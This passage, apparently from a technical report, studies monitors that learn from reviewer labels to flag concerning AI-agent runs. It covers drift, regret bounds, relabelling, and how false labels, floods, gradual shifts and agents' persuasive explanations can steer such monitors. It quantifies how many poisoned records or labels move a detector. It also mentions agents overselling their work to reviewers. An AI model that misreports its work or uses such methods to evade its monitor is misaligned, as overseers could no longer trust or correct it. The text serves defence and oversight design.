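where p is a leaf's old share and q its new one. The result is 0 if all the shares are the same. If a tree with three leaves goes from shares of 50%, 30% and 20% to 50%, 20% and 30%, the divergence is 0.3 × ln(1.5) + 0.2 × ln(2/3), or about 0.04.

Some difference always arises by chance, so the program needs a threshold:

1. It splits a single window at random into two halves and computes the divergence between them for every tree.
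2. It repeats this ten times and averages the results for each tree.
3. It sets the threshold at the value that 95% of the trees stay below.

About 5% of the trees would exceed the threshold even without drift, so the program changes the forest only when at least 10% do. It then replaces each tree over the threshold with a new one grown from the latest window. Das and colleagues also describe a cruder method, which replaces the oldest 20% of the trees at every window. They say it often works well, but it discards trees even when nothing has changed.

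When the program replaces a tree, it discards the learned weights, and the new tree's leaves start at a default weight. If it replaced 25 trees in the branch example, the deletions would lose about a quarter of the learned weight that had lowered their ranking, and some might return to the list by chance. This effect would not last, because the program keeps the old labels and refits the weights at each window. The 30 labels from March would soon give the new trees weights that match the old verdict.

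This test detects traffic drift but not definition drift, because it uses only the runs' positions in the trees, not their labels. After the June decision, agents delete as many branches as before and in the same way, so every p still equals q, apart from chance, and no amount of extra traffic would reveal the change. A harmless new job that fills a few leaves, however, could trigger the test even though no verdict has changed.

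One setting in the streaming version gives some protection. The term that pulls the weights back towards equal values keeps its full strength instead of shrinking as labels accumulate. This limits how far old labels can push a group of runs down, but it also reduces the effect of new labels.

### What the theory of regret promises

Siddiqui and colleagues base their update on a branch of mathematics called online convex optimisation, which measures a learner by its regret. Let w_t be the monitor's weights when label t arrives, and f_t the loss that this label produces. After T labels,

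regret = sum of f_t(w_t) − the smallest possible sum of f_t(w) for any fixed w.

The first sum is the monitor's total loss. The second is the loss of the best single set of weights, chosen with all the labels known. For a well-known family of methods, regret grows no faster than the square root of T, written O(√T). Ignoring constants, the bound is 10 after 100 labels and 100 after 10,000, so the average per label falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

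The best single set of weights is a poor standard for judging a monitor once the definition has reversed. For example, an edge might have a weight w between 0 and 2. Reviewers give 1,000 harmless labels to runs that cross it, then the overseers reverse their view and reviewers give 1,000 concerning labels. With the linear loss, each harmless label adds −w and each concerning label adds +w, so every fixed weight has a total loss of 0. A monitor that never learned anything would therefore have no regret, even though a monitor with a weight of 2 before the reversal and 0 after it would have a loss of −2,000.

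Dynamic regret makes the comparison with a moving target instead. It replaces the fixed w by a sequence u_1, u_2, …, u_T, which can follow the definition as it changes. The bound then depends on the path length P, the total distance that the sequence moves:

P = sum of ‖u_t − u_(t−1)‖.

In the example with one edge, the better monitor moves once, from 2 to 0, so P is 2. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Zinkevich, which showed that an ordinary gradient method has a dynamic regret of O(√T × (1 + P)). *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) improved this to O(√(T × (1 + P))), which is the best possible in general. For 10,000 labels, again without constants, the bounds are:

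| Total movement P | Zinkevich's bound | Improved bound | Improved bound per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 400 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 9,999 | 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | about 1 |

A learner can keep up with a definition that moves little compared with the number of labels. A single abrupt reversal adds about as much to the bound as a slow drift over the same distance. If the definition keeps moving with every label, the bound is as large as the number of labels and gives no guarantee. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2021) notes that in the worst case dynamic regret must grow in proportion to T, the number of labels, so a cleverer method would not help.

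These bounds also cover only the labels that arrive. In the branch example, reviewers do not label the deletions after June, so they add nothing to either sum. The monitor could have zero regret while missing 500 concerning runs a day. Low dynamic regret is useful only if audits or re-queries keep providing labels from every part of the traffic.

The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives its guarantee for weights confined to a bounded set. The weights in the branch example have no upper limit, which is why 30 harmless labels take so long to undo. If the program capped each weight at 5, the deletions would reach a total of 20 instead of 124, and it would take three concerning labels instead of 29 to bring them back onto the list. Three mistaken labels could also bring them back, and someone would still have to supply the labels.

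### Forgetting and relabelling

A company can also remove the influence of old labels. The options differ mainly in whether anyone has to know what has changed.

| Method | Effect on the deletions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last 90 days of labels | They return to the list in June | Reviewers must reject harmless jobs again every quarter |
| Halve the effect of a label every 30 days | They return about 130 days after the labels | The same, spread out over time |
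| Relabel the old runs | They go to the top at once | Someone must know what changed |
| Date labels by policy version | The company can drop labels given under an old clause | Reviewers must record which clause they applied |
| Give the monitor the current policy | It can apply the new rule immediately | Works only for written standards |

A sliding window keeps only recent labels. Once the labels from March expire, the four weights return to 1, and reviewers see the deletions again and can judge them afresh. This happens even if no reviewer has labeled a deletion as concerning. But the window also discards labels for rare problems. If a serious kind of leak turns up once a year, a 90-day window will have dropped its label long before the next case.

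Decaying weights reduce the influence of old labels more smoothly. If the effect of each label halves every 30 days, the 30 harmless labels count as 15 after one month and as 1.5 after about 130 days. The total is then 4 × (1 + 1.5) = 10, and the deletions reappear. If they are still harmless, one new label stops them from reappearing for about another three weeks. The company therefore has to regularly review things it already knows, and can choose a half-life according to how many such reviews it has time for. It could let concerning labels decay more slowly than harmless ones, since they are much rarer and losing one does more damage.

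Relabelling is more exact. If reviewers change the 30 March verdicts to "concerning", the weights fall to 0 and the deletions move immediately to the top of the list. Other runs that cross the same edges also rise, including some harmless ones that reviewers then have to move back down. Relabelling also works only if the company has kept the runs, because a monitor that stores only weights cannot separate the influence of one old label from that of the others.

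Dated policy versions make relabelling manageable. Suppose the policy has 40 clauses and the overseers change one. If each label records the policy version and the clause that the reviewer applied, the company can withdraw the labels under that clause and keep the rest. Without that record, it must either keep outdated labels or throw away good ones. Harmless verdicts are harder to update because a reviewer who passes a run usually has no particular clause in mind, so someone has to search those runs for the behaviour that the changed clause describes.

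For most companies a combination seems best: relabelling when the overseers announce a change, and slow decay for the changes that nobody announces.

### Evidence gates after a reversal

LiSA and VEPA, the two guardrails that learn policies or rules from corrections, apply a policy or rule only after enough consistent labels support it. When reviewers reverse a standard, the same gate has to switch off a rule that may have been right for months. The figures below show how many contradicting labels that takes, calculated from the gates' formulas rather than measured in tests of either system.

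| Supporting labels | LiSA's gate at 0.8 | LiSA's gate at its default of 0.55 | VEPA's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| 300 | 60 | about 210 | about 16 |

With 30 supporting labels, the 5% quantile in LiSA's gate is 0.82 after two contradictions and 0.79 after three, which is below the 0.8 threshold. A rule with 300 supporting labels stays in force until the 60th contradiction. The rules a company has relied on longest therefore take the longest to remove. If labels on the affected runs come only from the audits described earlier, three contradictions take about a month to accumulate and 60 take more than a year and a half.

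Fast removal isn't always a good sign, since three mistaken labels would also switch off a perfectly good rule with 30 supporting ones.

Contradictions may also arrive slowly. Kim and colleagues' LiSA updates a broad policy's counts only when it has used the policy in a decision and then receives feedback on that decision. Since users are more likely to report wrongful refusals than wrongful permissions, LiSA, too, will probably adapt faster when a standard is relaxed than when it is tightened.

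The monitor has to adopt the new rule as well as switch off the old one. At a threshold of 0.8, LiSA needs 13 uncontradicted labels to adopt the new rule, and the reports that contradict the old policy can serve as support for its replacement. LiSA's local rules would be of little help. After a reversal, the old and new cases differ only in their date, so these rules would probably separate them by some accidental detail.

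VEPA, by contrast, drops an old rule quickly but needs many new labels to accept the opposite rule. Nguyen and colleagues keep all past labels, and VEPA checks each new rule against every stored event that the rule covers. If reviewers labelled 300 past deletions harmless, a new rule that refuses deletions starts with 300 contradictions and, by VEPA's formula, would need about 5,700 supporting labels to take effect. Even with 30 such past labels, it would need about 580.

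Two other parts of VEPA also make the change harder. The regression test counts a new rule's changes to decisions that agree with old labels as damage. VEPA also does not accept conflicting rules, so it must delete or narrow the old rule before adding the new one. It will therefore probably end up with no active rule for deletions and leave them to the language-model judge. If the judge knows about the new standard, this is safer than continuing to allow deletions.

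Relabelling or withdrawing the old labels solves most of this problem at once. Without the 300 old labels, the new rule again needs 13 labels. Dated policy versions are therefore nearly necessary for VEPA.

### Monitors that read the current policy

If the overseers can write down the new standard, a monitor that reads it before each verdict doesn't have to wait for new labels, though its verdicts may not follow the written standard.

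Feng and colleagues released AdaGuard, a family of models trained to adapt to policy changes, in September 2026. Each model receives a policy of 1 to 100 rules and the record of an agent's run, and returns a short analysis and a list of the rules the agent broke. The training set has 10,939 examples and the test set has 1,000. Some examples keep the run fixed and change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy, which can change the correct verdict. Others keep the policy fixed and change what the agent did. A third group changes only the order or names of the rules, or adds rules the agent did not break, and the model has to learn that these changes do not affect the verdict.

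The researchers also tested the models on DynaBench, an outside benchmark with a different set of user-written rules. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| | AdaGuard's own test set | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| AdaGuard, 4 billion parameters | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
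| Jev, a commercial model | 82.4% | 83.6% |

AdaGuard is clearly the best on its own test set but falls behind all three other models on DynaBench. Much of its advantage may therefore come from familiarity with the kind of policy and run that its makers produced. It handles long policies well on its own test set, where the larger model was right in 88.4% of cases with 51 to 100 rules. It named exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.1% of all cases, compared with 52.7% for GPT-5.2.

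The larger model wrongly flagged about 3% of the compliant examples and missed about 18% of the violations. At that rate of false flags, the company with 100,000 runs a day would get about 3,200 of them a day. GPT-5.2 missed only about 6% of the violations but wrongly flagged about 42% of the compliant examples.

Feng and colleagues do not report how often the model judges the same run correctly under both versions of a policy, which would be the most useful figure for a changed definition. If the model is as accurate on these pairs as on everything else, it gets both judgments right for between 79% (100% minus twice the 10.5% error rate) and 89.5% of pairs. All the results also come from single training runs.

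Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) report a much less encouraging result in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They tested whether a language model that grades answers changes its verdict when the criterion is reversed. The answers came from medical chatbots, not agents. The researchers took 1,000 conversations, each with a criterion written by clinicians, and had a language model rewrite each criterion to ask for the opposite. The conversation and the answer stayed the same, so the verdict should have changed every time. It changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by the chatbot Gemma and in 32.2% for answers by the chatbot LLaMA.

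In most of the failures (82.4% for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA), the judge decided that the answer violated both the original criterion and its opposite. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because a vague answer can violate both the original criterion and a badly reversed one, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand. But the same judge also did badly when the researchers kept the criterion and reversed the answer. It changed its verdict correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%.

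Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria, without the answers. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that accuracy would come from criteria that are hard to meet, so the result does not prove that the judge ignored the answers. But it suggests that a criterion's wording can affect the verdict independently of what the criterion requires.

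All the verdicts in this study came from one judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, old model. The larger models in the AdaGuard comparison are much better at applying rules that users write. Still, the study is a reason to test a monitor before relying on it, and the test takes little work. A company can take 100 stored runs to which a clause clearly applies, reverse the clause, and count how many verdicts change. If only a third do, the monitor will keep giving the old verdict on most of the affected runs after the company edits the policy.

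If the overseers change their standard without updating the written policy, even a monitor that follows the policy perfectly will apply the old standard. In that case, labels are still the only sign of the change.

### Testing a monitor whose target moves

Classifiers are usually tested against a fixed set of correct answers, but some of those answers become wrong when the definition changes. A fairer test records the monitor's score for each run before reviewers label it, then compares the score with the label. The monitor can then learn from the label, but it can't change the recorded score. Nguyen and colleagues test VEPA this way, one batch at a time.

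They report a cumulative score over all predictions since the start. This is reasonable for comparing systems on a steady stream, but it hides a sudden failure. Suppose the same number of concerning runs arrives each day, and a monitor catches 90% of them for 90 days. The definition then changes, and the monitor catches only 30% for the next ten days. Its cumulative score is still 84%. A score for just the last week would show the drop quickly, and would also show how long the monitor took to recover.

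The company should use the definition that applied in May to judge how well the monitor worked that month. To decide whether the monitor is ready for future runs, it should rescore old runs under the current definition. Both checks require stored runs, saved copies of the monitor, and verdicts on the same runs under each version of the definition.

Suppose the company keeps 400 such runs, and the definitions of March and June give different verdicts on 40 of them. It tests two saved copies of its monitor against the June definition:

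| Correct under the June definition | 360 runs with unchanged verdicts | 40 runs with changed verdicts | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor saved in March | 350 | 2 | 88% |
| Monitor saved in July | 345 | 31 | 94% |

The March monitor is wrong about almost everything that changed, although its overall figures are only slightly worse than the July monitor's. The July monitor has learned most of the new definition but makes five mistakes elsewhere. A company that looked only at the last column could easily keep using the old monitor. Such a test should include many runs that the monitor ranks low, because a set of runs that reviewers once picked from the top of the list would contain none of the deletions from the branch example.

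The published experiments on LiSA and VEPA do not test a changed definition. Kim and colleagues flip some of the reports at random, and Nguyen and colleagues also falsify labels for one kind of attack, but the correct verdict on each event never changes. The monitor does best in these tests if it resists the contradicting labels. When reviewers really do reverse a standard, the monitor should follow the new labels, and a design that scores well on noisy labels could be slow to do so. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not capture changing norms in an organisation.

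AdaGuard's test set includes runs whose correct verdict changes, but the model is given the new policy, so it doesn't have to learn the change from reviewers. Researchers don't yet know how quickly an agent monitor recovers when only the labels change. They could conveniently test this on VEPA's mixed stream by reversing the correct verdict on one common kind of event after the fifth of the stream's ten rounds, then counting how many labels each system needs before it gets those events right again.

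## Manipulation of the feedback that trains the monitor

When labels on branch deletions switch from concerning to harmless, the overseers may have changed their standard, or someone else may be mislabeling deletions so that the monitor stops flagging them. The monitor should adopt the overseers' change and resist anyone else's, but the labels look the same in both cases. Most of the careful measurements of this problem come from network security around 2010. For agents, the most direct evidence is a small experiment with VEPA, the guardrail that learns executable rules.

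### Who can influence the feedback channel

| Who | Route to the monitor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Verdicts on the runs they read | A reviewer passes whatever a friend's agents do |
| Users | Reports of wrong decisions | A team in a hurry reports every block as a mistake |
| Policy editors | The written policy and the rules | An editor adds an exception that covers more than anyone approved |
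| Outsiders | Web pages, emails and files that agents read | A page changes what hundreds of agents do, and the new behaviour starts to look normal |
| Agents | Their actions and their explanations | A confident explanation leads a reviewer to pass a run |

Labels can be wrong even if nobody in the table is hostile. If an agent oversells its work, as some did in Transluce's data, a reviewer who trusts its summary can assign the wrong label.

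A policy edit can have far more effect than a single verdict. In the running example, a verdict is one of the 200 labels the company collects each day. But if the monitor reads the current policy before every decision, one edit to that policy affects all 100,000 daily runs at once, without passing any evidence gate. The right to edit policies therefore needs at least as much protection as the right to label runs.

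### False labels, gradual shifts, floods and persuasion

A false label is a verdict that the person giving it knows is wrong. The other kinds of manipulation can work even if every reviewer is honest.

In a gradual shift, agents do something unusual a little more often each week while the labels stay unchanged, and a detector that keeps re-estimating what is normal scores the behavior as less and less unusual. With the logarithmic score described at the start, a pattern's score drops from 9.2 to 4.6 as it spreads from one run in 10,000 to one in 100. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* describes this kind of poisoning as drift that an adversary causes with harmless-looking data, and estimates how many such records the adversary would need.

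A flood of harmless alarms uses up the reviewers' time. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) mentions that an adversary may send so much nonsense that the operators switch the detector off. *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* (Rubinstein) describes a spam filter that wrongly rejected 40% of legitimate mail when hostile messages made up only 1% of its training data.

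The flood of runs also weakens a monitor that learns from reviewers, because once they correctly label those runs harmless, the monitor lowers the scores of all similar runs, including any concerning ones.

A persuaded reviewer gives a wrong verdict and believes it. Checking who sent each label therefore helps against false labels from strangers, but does little against shifts, floods or persuasion.

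### Why a monitor that learns fast is easier to steer

In the branch example, every deletion crosses four edges of weight 1, and a run stays on the reviewers' list if its total weight is 10 or less. At a learning rate of 1, two labels of "harmless" raise the total to 12, which takes the deletions off the list. At a rate of 0.1, removing them takes 16 labels.

With the faster rate, reviewers need 14 fewer labels to teach the monitor that deletions are harmless, whether the overseers have honestly decided this or a reviewer is being dishonest. The update formula has no term for the motive behind a label, so any setting that speeds up honest corrections also speeds up false ones. Forgetting has the same drawback, because a monitor that drops labels after 90 days also drops the old verdicts that would have contradicted a false label.

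Deliberate manipulation can look just like definition drift. In both cases, the verdicts on one kind of run change over a few weeks without a new policy to explain it. Blind re-review of old runs confirms the change but doesn't show its cause. Having several reviewers judge the same runs without knowing each other's verdicts helps distinguish the two. If the overseers' standard has really moved, most reviewers will give the new verdict, but if one reviewer is falsifying labels, the others will mostly give the old one. This comparison fails if all the reviewers have read the same misleading explanation, so some of them should judge the runs without seeing it.

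A company can also be too suspicious. If it treats every unexplained change as an attack, its monitor will stay on an outdated standard, and users whose reports have no effect will probably stop sending them.

### How far an adversary can shift a simple detector

Kloft and Laskov worked out the trade-off between adapting to new data and resisting manipulation for one of the simplest detectors. They asked how far someone who knows everything about the detector could move its centre by adding records. The centre is the average of the records the detector has seen, and the detector flags any record more than a fixed distance (the radius) from it. Every record it accepts becomes part of the average, and it uses no labels.

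Let n be the number of records at the start, i the number of added records, and D the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. If the detector keeps all its data, D is at most ln(1 + i/n). If it keeps a window of fixed size n, D can reach i/n. The table gives the number of added records needed when n is 1,000 and all the new data come from the adversary.

| Shift of the centre | All data kept | Window of 1,000 records |
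|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

If a detector keeps all its data, the effort needed to manipulate it grows exponentially, because each new record has less influence as the collection grows. But honest changes also have less influence, and Kloft and Laskov point out that this defeats the purpose of an adaptive detector.

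A long memory also gives almost no protection against small shifts. Moving the centre by 0.18 radii takes 180 records with the window and 197 without it. Small shifts can be enough, since the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the boundary in Kloft and Laskov's 2012 journal version, which tested the theory on real web requests and 20 known attacks on web servers.

Few adversaries control all the data. Suppose that a share ν of the new records is hostile and the rest are honest. Each record moves the centre by 1/n of its distance from it. A hostile record can pull the centre forward by at most one radius divided by n, and an honest one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, so on average the shift can't exceed

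D = ν / (1 − ν).

The limit is about 0.05 radii for a share of 5%, 0.25 for 20% and 1 for 50%, however long the adversary continues. The size of the window affects only how fast the centre moves. With a share of 5%, the centre covers 95% of the possible distance after about 3,150 records if the window holds 1,000, and after about 315,000 if it holds 100,000. A larger window therefore gives people more time to notice the shift, but it slows honest adaptation by the same factor.

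Rearranged, the formula gives D / (1 + D) as the share an adversary needs to hide a particular attack. This threshold ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% across the 20 attacks. Simulations closely matched the predicted thresholds. For the attack with the 15.2% threshold, a share of 14% failed and 16% succeeded.

### What a false-alarm limit adds

The limit on the shift assumes that the detector accepts every honest record. In practice, as the centre moves, honest records on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector flags them and excludes them from the average, so they no longer pull the centre back and the shift speeds up.

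Those false alarms are also a warning. Kloft and Laskov therefore set a maximum false-alarm rate, α. If the detector flags more than that share of honest records, it discards what it has learned and returns to a saved safe state. The expected shift is then at most

D = (ν + α × (1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν) × (1 − α)).

For a hostile share of 5%, this gives a shift of 0.053 radii if α is zero, 0.058 if α is 0.5%, and 0.108 if α is 5%. A limit of 0.5% therefore preserves nearly all of the original protection, while 5% allows about twice the shift. If the limit is too strict, ordinary fluctuations keep stopping the learning, but 0.5% was workable on the web data. To measure the rate reliably, Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it.

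The formulas describe unlabelled data and a single centre, so a company shouldn't apply them directly to a forest or a set of rules. It is still useful to consider the share of the data an attacker controls. Controlling 5% of the company's runs means controlling 5,000 a day, but controlling 5% of the labels takes only 10 labels. If five reviewers divide the work equally, each supplies 20% of the labels.

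Even these overall shares can mislead. Honest records all protect the centre because they count towards the same average, but honest labels protect the monitor's verdict on a kind of run only if they concern similar runs. Someone who labels a kind of run that nobody else reviews therefore controls 100% of the labels that matter for it.

### ANTIDOTE: medians instead of averages

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence for a detector that retrains on network traffic, and *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports the measurements in detail. The traffic came from Abilene, a research network spanning the United States. The original detector used principal component analysis, a standard method based on averages and variances, to find the main patterns in a week of traffic. It then flagged any five-minute period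 in the following week that didn't fit them.

Nelson simulated an attempt to overload the network on each of 144 routes in each of 2,016 five-minute periods. The detector missed 3.67% of the attempts when it was trained on clean data. It missed 28% when an adversary who could see one link had added traffic during the training week, raising the average load by 10%, and 38% when the adversary could see the whole network.

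ANTIDOTE replaces averages and variances with measures based on medians. The five runs in the earlier example changed 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000 files. Their average is 202.8, almost entirely because of one run, but their median is 4. Their distances from the median are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 996. The median of those distances, which measures spread, is 1, while the standard deviation is about 400. An adversary has to control half the data to move a median-based measure arbitrarily far.

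When an adversary who saw one link added the same traffic, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many attempts as the original detector. It performed very slightly worse on clean data.

ANTIDOTE also resisted gradual shifts better than the original detector. When the added traffic grew by 2% a week, the original detector was missing more than half the attempts after ten weeks, while ANTIDOTE was missing fewer than a fifth. When the added traffic grew faster, ANTIDOTE's misses rose for a few weeks and then fell, because it classified more of that traffic as abnormal and excluded it from its training.

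The multi-week tests used artificial traffic whose normal pattern never changed. Nelson chose this because the real traffic varied so much that the original detector often did badly from one week to the next even without an adversary. Agents' runs are probably at least as unstable, since companies keep changing models and tools. Medians are also slow to reflect honest change. If 30% of a company's teams adopt a new tool, the median run may hardly move, and the detector may keep flagging those teams until the tool is much more common.

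Newer defences don't necessarily address this problem. Paracha (2026), a doctoral thesis, combines cleaning the training data with training on deliberately altered features. The resulting classifiers, which included random forests, kept accuracy above 90% and recall above 75% against three kinds of poisoning. But these were general-purpose classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about a monitor that keeps learning from a few verdicts a day.

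### Why random mistakes are a weak test

Suppose a monitor has 1,000 labels, 20 for each of 50 kinds of run. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, each kind has about two wrong labels, and the chance that most of a given kind's labels are wrong is less than one in a million. But someone who can choose which labels to falsify needs only 20, or 2% of the total, to control everything the monitor learns about one kind.

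Kim et al. and Nguyen et al. flipped labels at random, so their tests show how LiSA and VEPA cope with careless reviewers but are much weaker evidence of how they cope with dishonest ones.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a harder test in an appendix. They falsified feedback only on cases of prompt injection, where text the agent reads, such as a web page, gives it instructions its user never intended. The false feedback made up 10% of the observed labels. VEPA's F1 on the mixed stream still rose from 0.68 to 0.83. LiSA finished at about 0.78 and AGrail at about 0.75. The strongest rival reached 0.81, so it must have been one of the simpler rule learners.

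The 0.83 is an average over all kinds of case, and Nguyen and colleagues do not give a separate score for prompt injection, the only kind under attack. A monitor could fail badly on prompt injection and still score well overall. The averaging may be why the targeted labels seemed to do less damage than random ones, which brought VEPA down to about 0.81.

The scoring may also have hidden some of the damage. In the random-noise test, the score covered only the events that VEPA's active rules decided. If the same was true here, false labels that switched off a rule about prompt injection would also have removed the events that rule would have decided from the score.

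It is also unclear whether the 10% refers to all the labels or only to those on prompt-injection cases. Half the verdicts were revealed, so 10% of all labels would be about 165, which would be a serious attack on one category. If it means 10% of the prompt-injection labels, honest labels still outnumbered false ones by nine to one, and the test was hardly more severe than random noise. VEPA's lead of 0.02 over the next-best method is no larger than the usual variation between repetitions.

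The same appendix contains the test with scarce feedback. VEPA scored 0.79 with 5% of the verdicts, 0.81 with 10%, 0.83 with 25% and 0.86 with half, and it led the other systems throughout. Nguyen and colleagues did not combine scarce and false feedback, although a real company could easily face both. With 5% of the verdicts, the monitor learns from only about 165 labels, so the 13 that a new rule needs to take effect are 8% of the total.

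### Counting reporters instead of reports

The reliability of an evidence gate depends on how independent its evidence is. Suppose each reporter has a 10% chance of being wrong about some question. The chance that 13 reports are all wrong is one in ten trillion if 13 people judge the question independently, but 10% if one person files them all.

LiSA and VEPA would treat both sets of reports alike. VEPA gives each labelled observation its own number, but neither its formula nor LiSA's counts of supporting and contradicting reports take into account who supplied the label. At LiSA's default threshold, one user could activate a policy with five reports in an afternoon.

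A formula from survey statistics shows how much dependent reports are worth. If n reports have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Thirteen reports count as about six if ρ is 0.1, as two if it is 0.5, and as one if it is 1. Reports from one account should count as nearly one. So should reports from several accounts that belong to the same person, or from several people who all relied on one agent's account of what happened. Counting accounts is easy, but finding out whether their owners reached their conclusions separately usually takes a conversation.

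### Persuading the reviewers

An agent's explanation can sway whoever judges its run. Anthropic hides agents' messages from its automatic monitor partly for this reason. That monitor is a language model, and human reviewers may respond differently to agents' explanations.

Human reviewers judge particular events from a log, and many have professional training. But they may have little time and no other account of why the agent acted as it did.

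Reviewers could record one verdict on the agent's actions before reading its explanation and another afterward. The company can then see how often explanations change verdicts, and have someone else check a sample of the changes. Some of the changes will be right, since an agent may point to a permission that the reviewer overlooked. Removing explanations would lose that information. Recording two verdicts takes longer, so a company might do this only for runs where the explanation would turn a concerning verdict into a harmless one.

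### What each defence costs

**Authenticated and logged feedback** adds almost no delay. A log that nobody can edit afterwards records each label with the reporter's account, the time, the run and the policy version. People should not label runs by their own agents, and an agent with access to its user's account should not be able to file reports in the user's name. The main drawback is the loss of anonymous reports, which some employees may prefer when they complain about a colleague's project. The log doesn't stop an authorised reviewer from lying, but most of the other defences depend on having one.

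**Limits on each source's influence** can prevent a small team's monitor from learning at all. If a rule needs 13 labels and at most three per person count, at least five people must contribute. This barely affects five reviewers who share the work, but two reviewers can supply at most six labels that count. A small team could let the overseers approve the rule instead.

**Majority verdicts** prevent any single reviewer from deciding a label. If three reviewers each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But if every run gets three reviews, 200 reviews cover only 66 runs, and a rule that would have collected 13 labels in a week takes about three weeks. It takes far less reviewing to get one verdict per run and ask for two more only on the 13 labels that are about to activate a rule. That adds 26 reviews, or just under an hour at two minutes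 each. For graded scores, the median can replace the majority. Neither method helps if the same explanation has misled all three reviewers.

With **delayed activation**, a new rule first goes through a trial period in which the monitor records what the rule would have decided but doesn't act on it, so people can look for surprises. The old rule stays in force during the trial. If the overseers have just decided that branch deletions are concerning, and there are 500 a day, a week's delay lets 3,500 through. It therefore makes sense to delay changes that relax the monitor and let stricter ones take effect sooner. Stricter changes still need a false-alarm limit, because false "concerning" labels could otherwise block ordinary work or overwhelm reviewers with alarms.

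The evidence gate can be uneven in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues note that VEPA accepts separate settings for rules that allow and rules that refuse. Lowering the tolerated error rate for allowing rules from 5% to 1% would raise the number of uncontradicted labels each one needs from 13 to 68.

**Tests on protected reference cases** take minutes of computing time. Before an update goes live, the new monitor judges runs whose verdicts the overseers have already settled and ordinary feedback can't change. Nelson describes a defence for the spam filter with a similar purpose, called Reject On Negative Impact. An honest change of definition will also fail the test, and the update then has to wait until the overseers rescore the affected cases. The wait is useful because someone has to decide whether the change was intended. The test can't reveal damage to kinds of run that are missing from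 the set, and few people should know which runs the set contains.

**Rollback** has no drawback until the company uses it. If false labels began 30 days ago, returning to the last safe copy of the monitor discards 6,000 labels, most of them probably honest. With a good log, engineers can instead remove one person's labels and replay the rest. For the linear update, this removes that person's influence exactly, because labels add up. It is harder for written policies, because a language model may have combined honest and false reports in one sentence, and someone then has to rewrite that policy. The company should also rescore the runs that passed while the false labels were active.

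**A fixed core of rules** covers a few subjects on which the monitor does not adapt to feedback at all. For example, engineers could block feedback from ever relaxing the rules that stop agents from changing the monitor, its logs or the reviewers' accounts. VEPA's conflict checker could help enforce this because it rejects any rule that contradicts an existing one, but engineers would also have to prevent the language model from deleting or rewriting the core rules. If a core rule is wrong, it will keep blocking legitimate work until the overseers change it by hand, so the core should be small.

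Suppose the overseers really do want to allow a kind of run that the monitor flags, and reviewers collect two labels a day for it. Collecting the 13 labels takes a week, the extra verdicts take an hour, and a trial period takes another week. Two weeks of unnecessary flags is usually tolerable. When it isn't, the overseers can edit the written policy directly, but two people should have to approve the edit because it bypasses the checks on labels.
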